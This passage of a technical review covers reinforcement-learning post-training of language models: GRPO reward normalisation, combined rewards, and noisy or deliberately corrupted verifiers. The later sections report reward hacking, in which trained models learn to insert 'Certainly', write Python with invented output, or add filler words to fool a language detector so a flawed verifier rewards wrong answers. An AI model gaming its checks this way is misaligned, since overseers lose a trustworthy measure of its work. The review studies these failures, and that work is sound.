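Over an episode these changes add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which is at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. Despite the bonus's small size, all eleven runs that kept it under ordinary standard-deviation normalisation collapsed, with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In ALFWorld the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that dislikes surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

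When every episode in a group fails, the rewards differ almost entirely because of the bonus, and normalisation enlarges those differences. The size of this effect depends on which rewards are grouped together. Wang's software sampled four episodes per task but pooled the rewards of all their steps, up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage in a pool of n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for n = 4 and about 14 for n = 200. Wang measured advantages of roughly ±7 to ±9, with no trend as λ varied from 0.01 to 0.1. Final success was 0% or 1% at every setting.

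Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of runs without the bonus. When groups in which every episode failed were skipped instead, success recovered only partly and remained 9.9 points short. A penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions was pooled with the bonus, but runs with the penalty and without the bonus never collapsed. Wang preregistered the 74 experimental conditions, which makes the result more convincing than a single failed run. However, it concerns one family of bonuses in tasks where success is rare.

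Wang also took the prediction task out of the reward and trained it through a separate loss. This did not harm the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. At 8 billion parameters, two of three seeds collapsed, and the third gave the best result of any run that used the real prediction targets.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, whatever the reward. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read documents over several turns and answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset. A valid answer earned a reward from 0 to 1 for its word overlap with the reference answer (F1), and a badly formatted one earned −2.

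| Training step | F1 on test questions | Badly formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% |

By the end, every response earned −2, so the advantages were zero and the policy could not recover. A larger penalty would not have helped, because Dou used groups of two, in which normalisation turns any two different rewards into +0.71 and −0.71. A response that earns 0.9 gets an advantage of +0.71 whether the other response earned 0.8 or −2.

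The lack of spread explains why the run couldn't recover, but not how it reached that state. If the error rate was about the same in training as in testing, roughly 17% of the pairs at step 100 still contained one valid and one invalid response, and each of those pairs pushed the model towards valid formatting. With groups of eight, about 55% would have contained both kinds of response. Dou had only two small GPUs and did not test larger groups.

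Dou's remedy rewards the agent for each document it reads, according to how much the document raises a frozen model's log-probability for the correct answer. The run with this reward reached an F1 of 0.518, with 12.3% of answers badly formatted. The extra reward restores variation within groups, but it also gives the agent information about which documents are useful, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of variation.

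Groups with identical rewards also matter in healthy runs, because they add nothing to the gradient but still count in the average. If 24 of 48 prompts have such groups, the average gradient is half as large as it would be without them. Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling when they dropped these prompts, but in the finished ScaleRL recipe, putting them back changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

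### Scaling by prompt, by batch or not at all

GRPO subtracts the mean of each prompt's rewards and divides by their standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, while REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole batch. The table shows the advantage each rule gives a correct answer in a batch of three prompts, which the model solves in one, four and seven of eight attempts respectively.

| Rule | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
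|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mean, prompt deviation (GRPO) | +2.47 | +0.94 | +0.35 |
| Prompt mean, batch deviation (ScaleRL) | +2.17 | +1.24 | +0.31 |
| Batch mean, batch deviation | +0.98 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Prompt mean, no division (Dr. GRPO) | +0.88 | +0.50 | +0.13 |

Dividing by a number that all prompts share preserves their relative weights. Under both ScaleRL and Dr. GRPO, a correct answer to the hardest prompt counts 1.75 times as much as one to the middle prompt, compared with 2.6 times under GRPO. Subtracting the batch mean gives every correct answer the same weight, and even a prompt with eight correct answers out of eight produces an update.

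Critics of GRPO call the extra weight it gives very hard and very easy prompts a bias, but Ge, Yin and colleagues, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend it as a step size that adapts to each prompt. They show that the variance of the rewards estimates how sharply the objective curves, and they prove faster convergence assuming that prompts barely interfere with one another. In a simple case where the model solves a prompt with probability p, the average gradient on the prompt's log-odds is p(1 − p), or √(p(1 − p)) after dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without this division, the gradient for a prompt with p = 0.02 is 13 times smaller than for one with p = 0.5, compared with only 3.6 times smaller when the division is applied.

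The choice of normalisation often matters little in practice. Khatri and colleagues compared the rules of GRPO, ScaleRL and Dr. GRPO and found almost the same performance ceiling with each. They chose the batch standard deviation because it was marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, also found no significant difference between normalising within a prompt, within a minibatch or not at all.

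Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 maths problems, with eight responses per prompt. With rewards of 1 and 0, normalising over the responses to each prompt was more stable and gave better final accuracy than normalising over the batch, under which training often collapsed. With rewards of 1 and −1, normalising over the batch worked well again. They conclude that the effect of normalisation depends on the scale of the reward.

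Their formula can't produce this effect, because subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation exactly cancels the change from rewards of 1 and 0 to 1 and −1. The effect must have another cause, perhaps a penalty that kept its old size, the order of operations in the code, or chance. The shaded bands around their curves show how much a run oscillates rather than how much seeds differ.

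The disagreement with ScaleRL is smaller than it looks. All three rules that Khatri and colleagues compared subtract the prompt's own mean, so they did not test the version that collapsed. They also used rewards of 1 and −1, which caused no trouble for Liu, Liu and colleagues either. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that combining the prompt mean with the batch standard deviation worked better than GRPO's rule, and ScaleRL uses the same combination.

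The difficulty of the problems probably also matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation made training unstable on easy problems, and that training improved when they left it out. If 98% of the answers in a batch are correct, the standard deviation is 0.14, so batch normalisation gives each wrong answer −7 and each correct one +0.14. On hard problems the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. It is unclear which mean this experiment used, because the text describes a batch-level mean but the formula averages over the responses to a single prompt.

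### Several rewards at once

Many recipes reward formatting, brevity or safety alongside correctness. The usual method adds the rewards and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information. For example, two responses might each be scored on two rewards, both either 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now satisfies both goals instead of one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that responses with equal totals get equal advantages, whatever mix of rewards produced the totals.

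GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

A_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_i,k − mean_k) / std_k

Here r_i,k is the reward of response i for goal k, and w_k is the weight of that goal. A last step normalises these sums over the batch. In the example, the response that satisfies both goals now gets +1.41 before that step.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this on tool calling, where the model must call the right function in a fixed format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the formatting reward was 0 or 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method.

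| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add, no division by the deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalise, then add (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

An average of 0% means that the version without the division failed to learn the format in all five runs. But removing the same division kept Wang's agents from failing. The results probably differ because, when all responses in a group are equally correct, GRPO scales the small format reward up to full size. That helps if the designer wants the model to learn the format and hurts if the small reward is a distraction.

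GDPO enlarges small rewards in every group. If a designer assigns 1 for correctness and 0.1 for formatting so that correctness matters more, normalisation removes that difference unless the weights w_k restore it afterwards. Recipes can also combine the approaches. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a format bonus of 0.5 to an accuracy score but keeps a judge model's score as a separate reward with its own coefficient.

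Rewards that pull in opposite directions cause a further problem, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes. The variance of a total is

Var(r_1 + r_2) = Var(r_1) + Var(r_2) + 2·Cov(r_1, r_2)

and a negative covariance can bring it close to zero. If every correct answer is long and every wrong one short, then paying 1 for correctness and 1 for brevity gives every response a total of 1. Any tiny third reward then decides all the advantages. Normalising the rewards separately avoids the tiny shared denominator, but two perfectly opposed advantages still cancel when the software adds them.

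Other evidence for GDPO is mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) repeats the comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same seeds for both versions. Accuracy held its peak in the version that normalises rewards before adding them, but peaked early and then declined in the version that adds them first. However, Verma's practitioner's handbook, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), has a chapter on GDPO titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different correction for correlated rewards, but does not claim that adding it to GDPO always helps. When added to GDPO, the correction multiplies all advantages in a batch by the same factor, and Adam would cancel much of that scaling.

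Lowering the weight of a reward may do less than a designer expects. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the limit. They attribute this to the length goal being much easier to meet. A second reason follows from GRPO's arithmetic. When all answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its weight.

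It works better to gate the length reward, so that a response earns it only if it is also correct. When every response in a group is wrong, none is rewarded for being short.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Each accuracy is an average over 16 attempts at each of 30 questions, so testing alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. The gaps of about 3 points between neighbouring rows could therefore be noise, and Liu, Dong and colleagues mention repeated runs only for tool calling. The effect of gating on length is far too large to be noise. However, a model that never answers correctly never receives the gated reward, so gating a format bonus could leave a weak model unable to learn the format.

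### Binary or graded rewards

A graded reward can distinguish a slightly better answer from a much better one, but dividing by each group's standard deviation removes this distinction between groups. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 become −1, 0 and +1, and so do rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this example to justify subtracting only the mean and multiplying the result by a fixed factor of 6. The outer rewards then become ±3 in the first group and ±0.3 in the second. In a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method improved faster as training went on and reached a higher peak than dividing by the standard deviation.

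Turning a graded reward into a binary one can change what the model learns. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models to be safer using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability p that a response is harmful. One version of the reward was 1 − p, and the other was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Responses with p = 0.45 and p = 0.02 earn the same binary reward, so a group of only such responses produces no update, while the graded reward still favours the safer ones.

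Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 32 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and two seeds for each version. A separate judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the responses but was not used in the reward. The main measure was the share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled harmful but Jev classified as safe with at least 93% confidence. Between the first 50 steps and steps 150–299, this share rose significantly for both seeds with the binary reward. With the graded reward, it fell in all 11 runs, and significantly in seven. The 11 runs included a second model and some other settings.

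The matched comparison has only two binary-reward runs and two graded-reward runs. If the reward made no difference and two of the four runs were going to get worse, there would be a one in six chance that both were binary. Three more graded runs on Llama, with weaker or stronger optimisation, also avoided the rise, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### One name for several algorithms

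Readers can't infer any of these choices from the fact that a paper used GRPO. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traces how seven open-source training frameworks, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, implement published methods. Six of the seven offer Dr. GRPO and three offer GDPO. In TRL, a single field in the GRPO trainer selects the loss, so a run can use another method's loss and still be called GRPO. Frameworks also use different names for the same option. The setting for a higher upper clipping limit is `clip_ratio_high` in verl, `epsilon_high` in TRL and `eps_clip_low_high` in OpenRLHF.

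A single default can change training considerably. TRL, for example, switched from averaging the loss within each response to averaging it over all tokens, a change Pan dates to August 2025. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers with the same advantage, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Under the original rule, both answers have the same total weight, so each token of the short one counts ten times as much. Under the newer rule, all tokens count equally, so the long answer has ten times the total weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over tokens helped base models but did little for models that had already been trained further.

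GRPO settings vary just as widely. Dou compares two responses per prompt with a KL coefficient of 0.10, while Lee and colleagues compare eight with a coefficient of 0.001. Wang samples four episodes per task but normalises over all their steps. A reader who saw only "GRPO, group size 4" might normalise over the four episode totals instead. That would keep every advantage within ±1.5, whereas Wang measured advantages of ±7 to ±9 before the agents collapsed.

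## Deliberately corrupted verifiers

Every rule for scaling rewards assumes that the verifier marked the responses correctly. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the verifier makes errors. They started with an error-free verifier and added one chosen type of error to each training run. The original verifier still scored every response, and its scores served as an oracle reward, a trusted measure of correctness that isn't used in training.

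Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps with DAPO, sampling four responses to each problem. They set the difficulty so that the models solved roughly 20% of problems at the start and about 90% after training with a correct verifier.

Some of the added errors were random, so the verifier gave the wrong verdict with a fixed probability, whatever the response contained. Others were systematic and depended on a property of the response, such as a keyword. A model can learn to avoid or trigger a systematic error, and a false positive that it can learn to trigger is exploitable. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each.

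| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
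| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed training. Egashira and colleagues also attribute OLMo's 80.0% to slower training, although the run stopped before the model caught up.

Rewarding the word "Certainly" caused scores to plateau. The models learned to open their responses with it and otherwise reasoned as usual. Once all four responses to a problem contain the word, they all earn 1, so the reward no longer favours correct arithmetic. Qwen's score still rose from 20.6% to 64.3%. But the untrained model already scores 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6, so much of that gain may come from more concentrated probabilities rather than better arithmetic.

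Rewarding "python" caused a collapse from about 21% to 0.6%. The models began to write Python code followed by a made-up output, since nothing ran the code. Gupta and Joshi describe this as a fall from 85.6% to 0.6%, but 85.6% is where the run with the correct verifier ended.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three seeds, and each verifier led to the same kind of outcome with all three. If two laboratories unknowingly used verifiers that differed in this way, the gap between their results would look like run-to-run variance.

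### Why a lower error rate can do more harm

A verifier's error rate measured before training describes only the responses the model writes at that point. Suppose a keyword appears in 5% of the model's wrong answers and always earns credit. The false positive rate then starts at 5%, but it can climb to 100% as the model learns to use the keyword. In the random case above, the rate stays at 50% because the model can't influence it.

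Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one so that it accepted errors on only one side. The one-sided version made fewer errors initially, but training with it led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. A two-sided tolerance gives the same credit to answers that are too high and too low, whereas training with a one-sided tolerance seems to push the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

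To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y_i), summed over all responses y_i in S_t

S_t is the set of responses containing the trigger, and A* is the advantage that the correct verifier would give them. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same problem. The researchers measured this value on the untrained OLMo model, then trained the model about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-token phrase. Four of the results show the pattern.

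| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same negative conditional advantage, but the rarer phrase did little harm, while the more common one resulted in a model that repeated its instructions over and over.

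Frequency probably matters because rewarded behaviours compete with one another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of GRPO in which the most common of several equally rewarded behaviours crowds out the rest. A phrase that appears in 13% of responses may start out more common than any single correct way of solving the problem, which is less likely for a phrase that appears in 6%. Each phrase had only one run, so any one result could be luck.

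Making a trigger unreliable gave correct answers an advantage. When the verifier rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all.

False negatives are less dangerous than false positives because a wrong answer still earns nothing. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. But a model can't work around a verifier that rejects every answer in some subject, because it never receives a reward there.

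The damage from a verifier error can depend on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word made no difference. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, the model collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, whereas the base models only plateaued. The random seed can also matter if a run has to produce a rare trigger by chance before it can learn to exploit it.

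### How much signal random errors leave

For random errors, a single number predicts the direction of learning. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability FPR (the false positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability FNR (the false negative rate). If the model solves a prompt with probability s, the expected reward is

q = s·(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)·FPR = FPR + J·s, with J = 1 − FPR − FNR

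On average, a correct response earns 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR, so J is the difference between them. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant FPR, and divides by the standard deviation. In large groups, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is therefore

J / √(q(1 − q))

Rad and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the model learns. If J is zero, as when every verdict is a coin toss, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones and the model gets worse.

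With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, q is 0.45 and the gap is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so about 70% of the signal remains. On a prompt that it solves 5% of the time, q is 0.135 and the gap is 2.05, compared with 4.59, so about 45% remains. Nearly all responses to the harder prompt are wrong, so even with a false positive rate of 0.1, 70% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

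Swapping the two error rates leaves J at 0.7 but changes which prompts suffer most.

| How often the model solves the prompt | Signal left with FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2 | Signal left with FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 36% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 36% | 45% |

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by adding random errors to the verifier while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy at J = 0.3 was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. This fits the table, since the model failed most of the problems.

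In theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the time needed. The table suggests a longer delay on very hard and very easy prompts. A delay can lower the final score in a run of fixed length. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that with a KL penalty, the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on J.

J doesn't explain the "python" collapse. That verifier never rejected a correct answer, so J was never below zero, and the theory predicts drift at worst. But the theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward. When a verifier accepts a keyword, wrong answers that contain it always earn a reward, and the model can learn to write more of them.

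### Errors in maths verifiers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) is the audit mentioned earlier, in which four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection is certainly a mistake. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default set-up of Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face. Another configuration of the same library gave the opposite verdict from the default on 49.9% of the answers.

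Another verifier returned no verdict for 12.7% of the correct answers, so its effect in training depends on whether the library gives these failures a reward of zero. It also allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

These rates don't carry over directly to training, because models don't write such variants equally often. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) therefore scored real responses, using 24,998 groups of eight from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and four verifier configurations different from the audit's. The average reward ranged only from 0.247 under the strictest configuration to 0.263 under the most lenient, and any two configurations gave an advantage different signs in at most 0.83% of groups. Verifier settings may matter less for clean answers to ordinary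 questions than the audit suggests.

Errors also tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.53 within groups. For measuring an error rate, a group of eight is then worth only about

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent responses. Some of this correlation may just reflect how much prompts differ. If the verifier misjudged every response to one prompt and none to another, the correlation across both would be 1, even though the errors within each prompt don't depend on one another. Xin did not separate this effect from shared answer formats.

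Model judges tend to accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. The judge's errors would mainly slow training if they were random, but J is a poor predictor of the outcome if the policy can trigger them.

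### Code tests that miss bugs

Code tests often accept wrong programs because a short test suite can't catch every bug. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether this harms training. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds for each set of tests, and changed only the tests that decided the reward. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

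Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but the models trained on them scored 0.20 points lower on new tasks graded with the extended tests. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. From the training curves alone, the weaker tests would have seemed to produce the better model.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 responses that had passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. About 48% (uncertainty range 36% to 61%) contained wrong code. The others failed because of problems such as faulty extended tests or time limits, so treating every disagreement as a bug would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

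These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passed every time, but the share of rewards going to them didn't grow during training. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. A likely reason for the lack of growth is that each gap in the tests belongs to a single task. Writing "python" earned credit on every arithmetic problem, whereas a bug that three particular tests miss doesn't help on other tasks. The share also didn't grow in two other model families, but all the models were small, and larger ones might find more general tricks.

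The gaps were also easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extended ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved rewards during training.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

Studies disagree on how much verifier error matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed all test results for a group of responses. When they did this to up to 20% of groups, the average reward on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of the reward after training without errors. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and from 40% it fell sharply. The data don't rule out larger losses, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

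The tolerance has a simple explanation. Reversing every result turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)·A − p·A = (1 − 2p)·A

At p = 0.2, 60% of the signal remains and it still points the right way.

Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of reversing 10% of the results. J is 0.8 for all four, but the outcomes differ.

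| What each error reverses | Final validation reward | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 4 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 | 6 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 2 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 2 |
| One test for one response | 0.852 | 2 |

Errors that affected single responses did more harm than errors that affected whole groups. Suppose the error rate is 10%, rewards are 1 and 0, and a group of eight responses has one correct response. If errors affect whole groups, 90% of such groups are unchanged. If they affect responses separately, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the seven wrong responses is rewarded. When exactly one is, it and the correct response both get an advantage of +1.62, a third less than the +2.47 the correct response would have had without the error. The correlated errors that Xin found could therefore do less damage than the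 same number of independent ones.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the test results with the verdicts of language models. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final reward was 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. They did one training run with each judge. Despite the paper's title, they explicitly make no claim about persistent biases.

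*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studied medical, legal and financial questions, where a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. Three expensive frontier models provided the reference verdicts. Training with a cheap open model, Gemma 4 26B, gave scores averaging 1 point below those from the best judge tested, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference models. An even cheaper judge saved 99.7% and lost 2.7 points. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results and never trained with the reference judges, so the loss from using a cheap judge could be larger than these gaps.

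A verifier's agreement with the reference verdicts was only a rough guide to how well the trained model performed. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score (F1) of 0.76, and training with it as the verifier produced one of the best models. Qwen3-8B had almost the same agreement score, but when it judged its own training, it ended up performing worse than before training. The paper doesn't establish why.

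*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier work which argued that models can learn from answer keys that are entirely wrong. In the dataset behind that argument, 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. When trained with these answers removed, a 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and no better than when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

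The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it already tended to give them. Its training reward averaged 149% higher than with correct answers. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the corrected examples rather than the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

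### Does the type of error explain the disagreement?

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are consistent with each other once you account for the type of error. In their view, random errors mainly slow learning, false positives that the policy can exploit cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or have little effect. Plesner and colleagues studied random flips, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

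The error rates also differ. The "good enough" conclusion is based mostly on rates of up to 30%, and the "destructive" conclusion mostly on rates of 50% or more. At 10%, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points is well within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. At 40% and above, Plesner and colleagues also found large losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a further experiment in which reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. Zhu and Kang found losses of just over 3 points on the same benchmark with 50% wrong answers. At similar rates, the type of error made less difference than the papers' titles suggest.

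Some results don't fit the scheme. A Llama model in the study cited by Gupta and Joshi collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although J was still positive, at 0.4. Zhu and Kang also used random integers as the reference answers. Almost no response can match such an answer, so J is close to zero and the model should drift, but its accuracy fell to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained level. When the reference answers were the model's own wrong answers, correct responses never earned a reward and J was negative, yet single-attempt accuracy ended slightly above the untrained level, probably because the model learned the answer format.

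The scheme also predicts little about errors that the policy can't trigger, since it allows both gradual damage and none. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the model, as the instruction-tuned Qwen showed, and often becomes clear only after training. The best support for the scheme therefore comes from studies that measured the errors before training. Egashira and colleagues' phrase experiment is one such study, although its prediction requires both the untrained model's responses and a correct verifier.

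*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every response. An audit before training measured the direction of each verifier's errors and how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, which together predicted the outcome. One verifier lowered the true reward in every repeated run even though it preferred the worse explanation in only 20.8% of comparisons, well below the 50% expected by chance.

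### What corrections recover

If the error rates are known, software can correct the reward:

r_corrected = (r − FPR) / J

On average, the corrected reward is 0 for a wrong response and 1 for a correct one. But GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so the methods adjust the advantages afterwards, as Gupta and Joshi note. Dividing by a small J also magnifies the remaining noise.

A variant called forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about 10% of the rejected responses. In results collected by Gupta and Joshi, forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a verifier designed to reject certain formats. With real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

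Forward correction failed to compensate for wrong answer keys, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Models trained with it on the uncorrected database examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected ones. The method applies the same average error rates to every question, so it does not identify which keys are wrong and still pushes the model towards the wrong answer on those questions.

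Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The data observed during a training run are in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, because these earn the same reward as correct answers. Their correction, which uses separate audits of some responses, makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for the errors.

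Egashira and colleagues tried using a correct verifier on some of the training steps. When they used it on every tenth step, runs that had previously plateaued were merely delayed, but the "python" collapse stopped only when they used it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept writing the trigger. Because the corrupted verifier then gave every response a reward of 1, it no longer influenced training, and the models learned only from the steps with the correct verifier.

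Using a more accurate verifier has helped less than its accuracy would suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained model, classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Consulting a small model only when a rule rejects an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each step by 6%. This second check recovers correct answers that the rule rejected, but it can also accept wrong ones, and the study didn't report how many.

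Repairing the data is sometimes simpler. Gupta and Joshi say that fixing the 18 weakest test suites in Zhang's study would remove about half of the undeserved reward. Judging by the gap of 0.20 points on new tasks, this repair would barely change the trained model, but it would make the training reward a better measure of the model's ability.

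## Why only some runs learn to exploit a flawed judge

In the experiments with corrupted verifiers, researchers planted one error at a time. A judge model in ordinary use has many flaws, and a policy may exploit one of them or none. A flaw affects training only once the policy writes the kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used this fact to predict, before training, which flaw a policy would exploit first.

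### Exposure

Their prediction multiplies three numbers:

exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the average number of such responses wrongly rewarded per step at the start of training. Egashira and colleagues had found signs that a trigger's frequency and its acceptance rate both matter, but they set the acceptance rates themselves, whereas real judges accept some patterns far more often than others.

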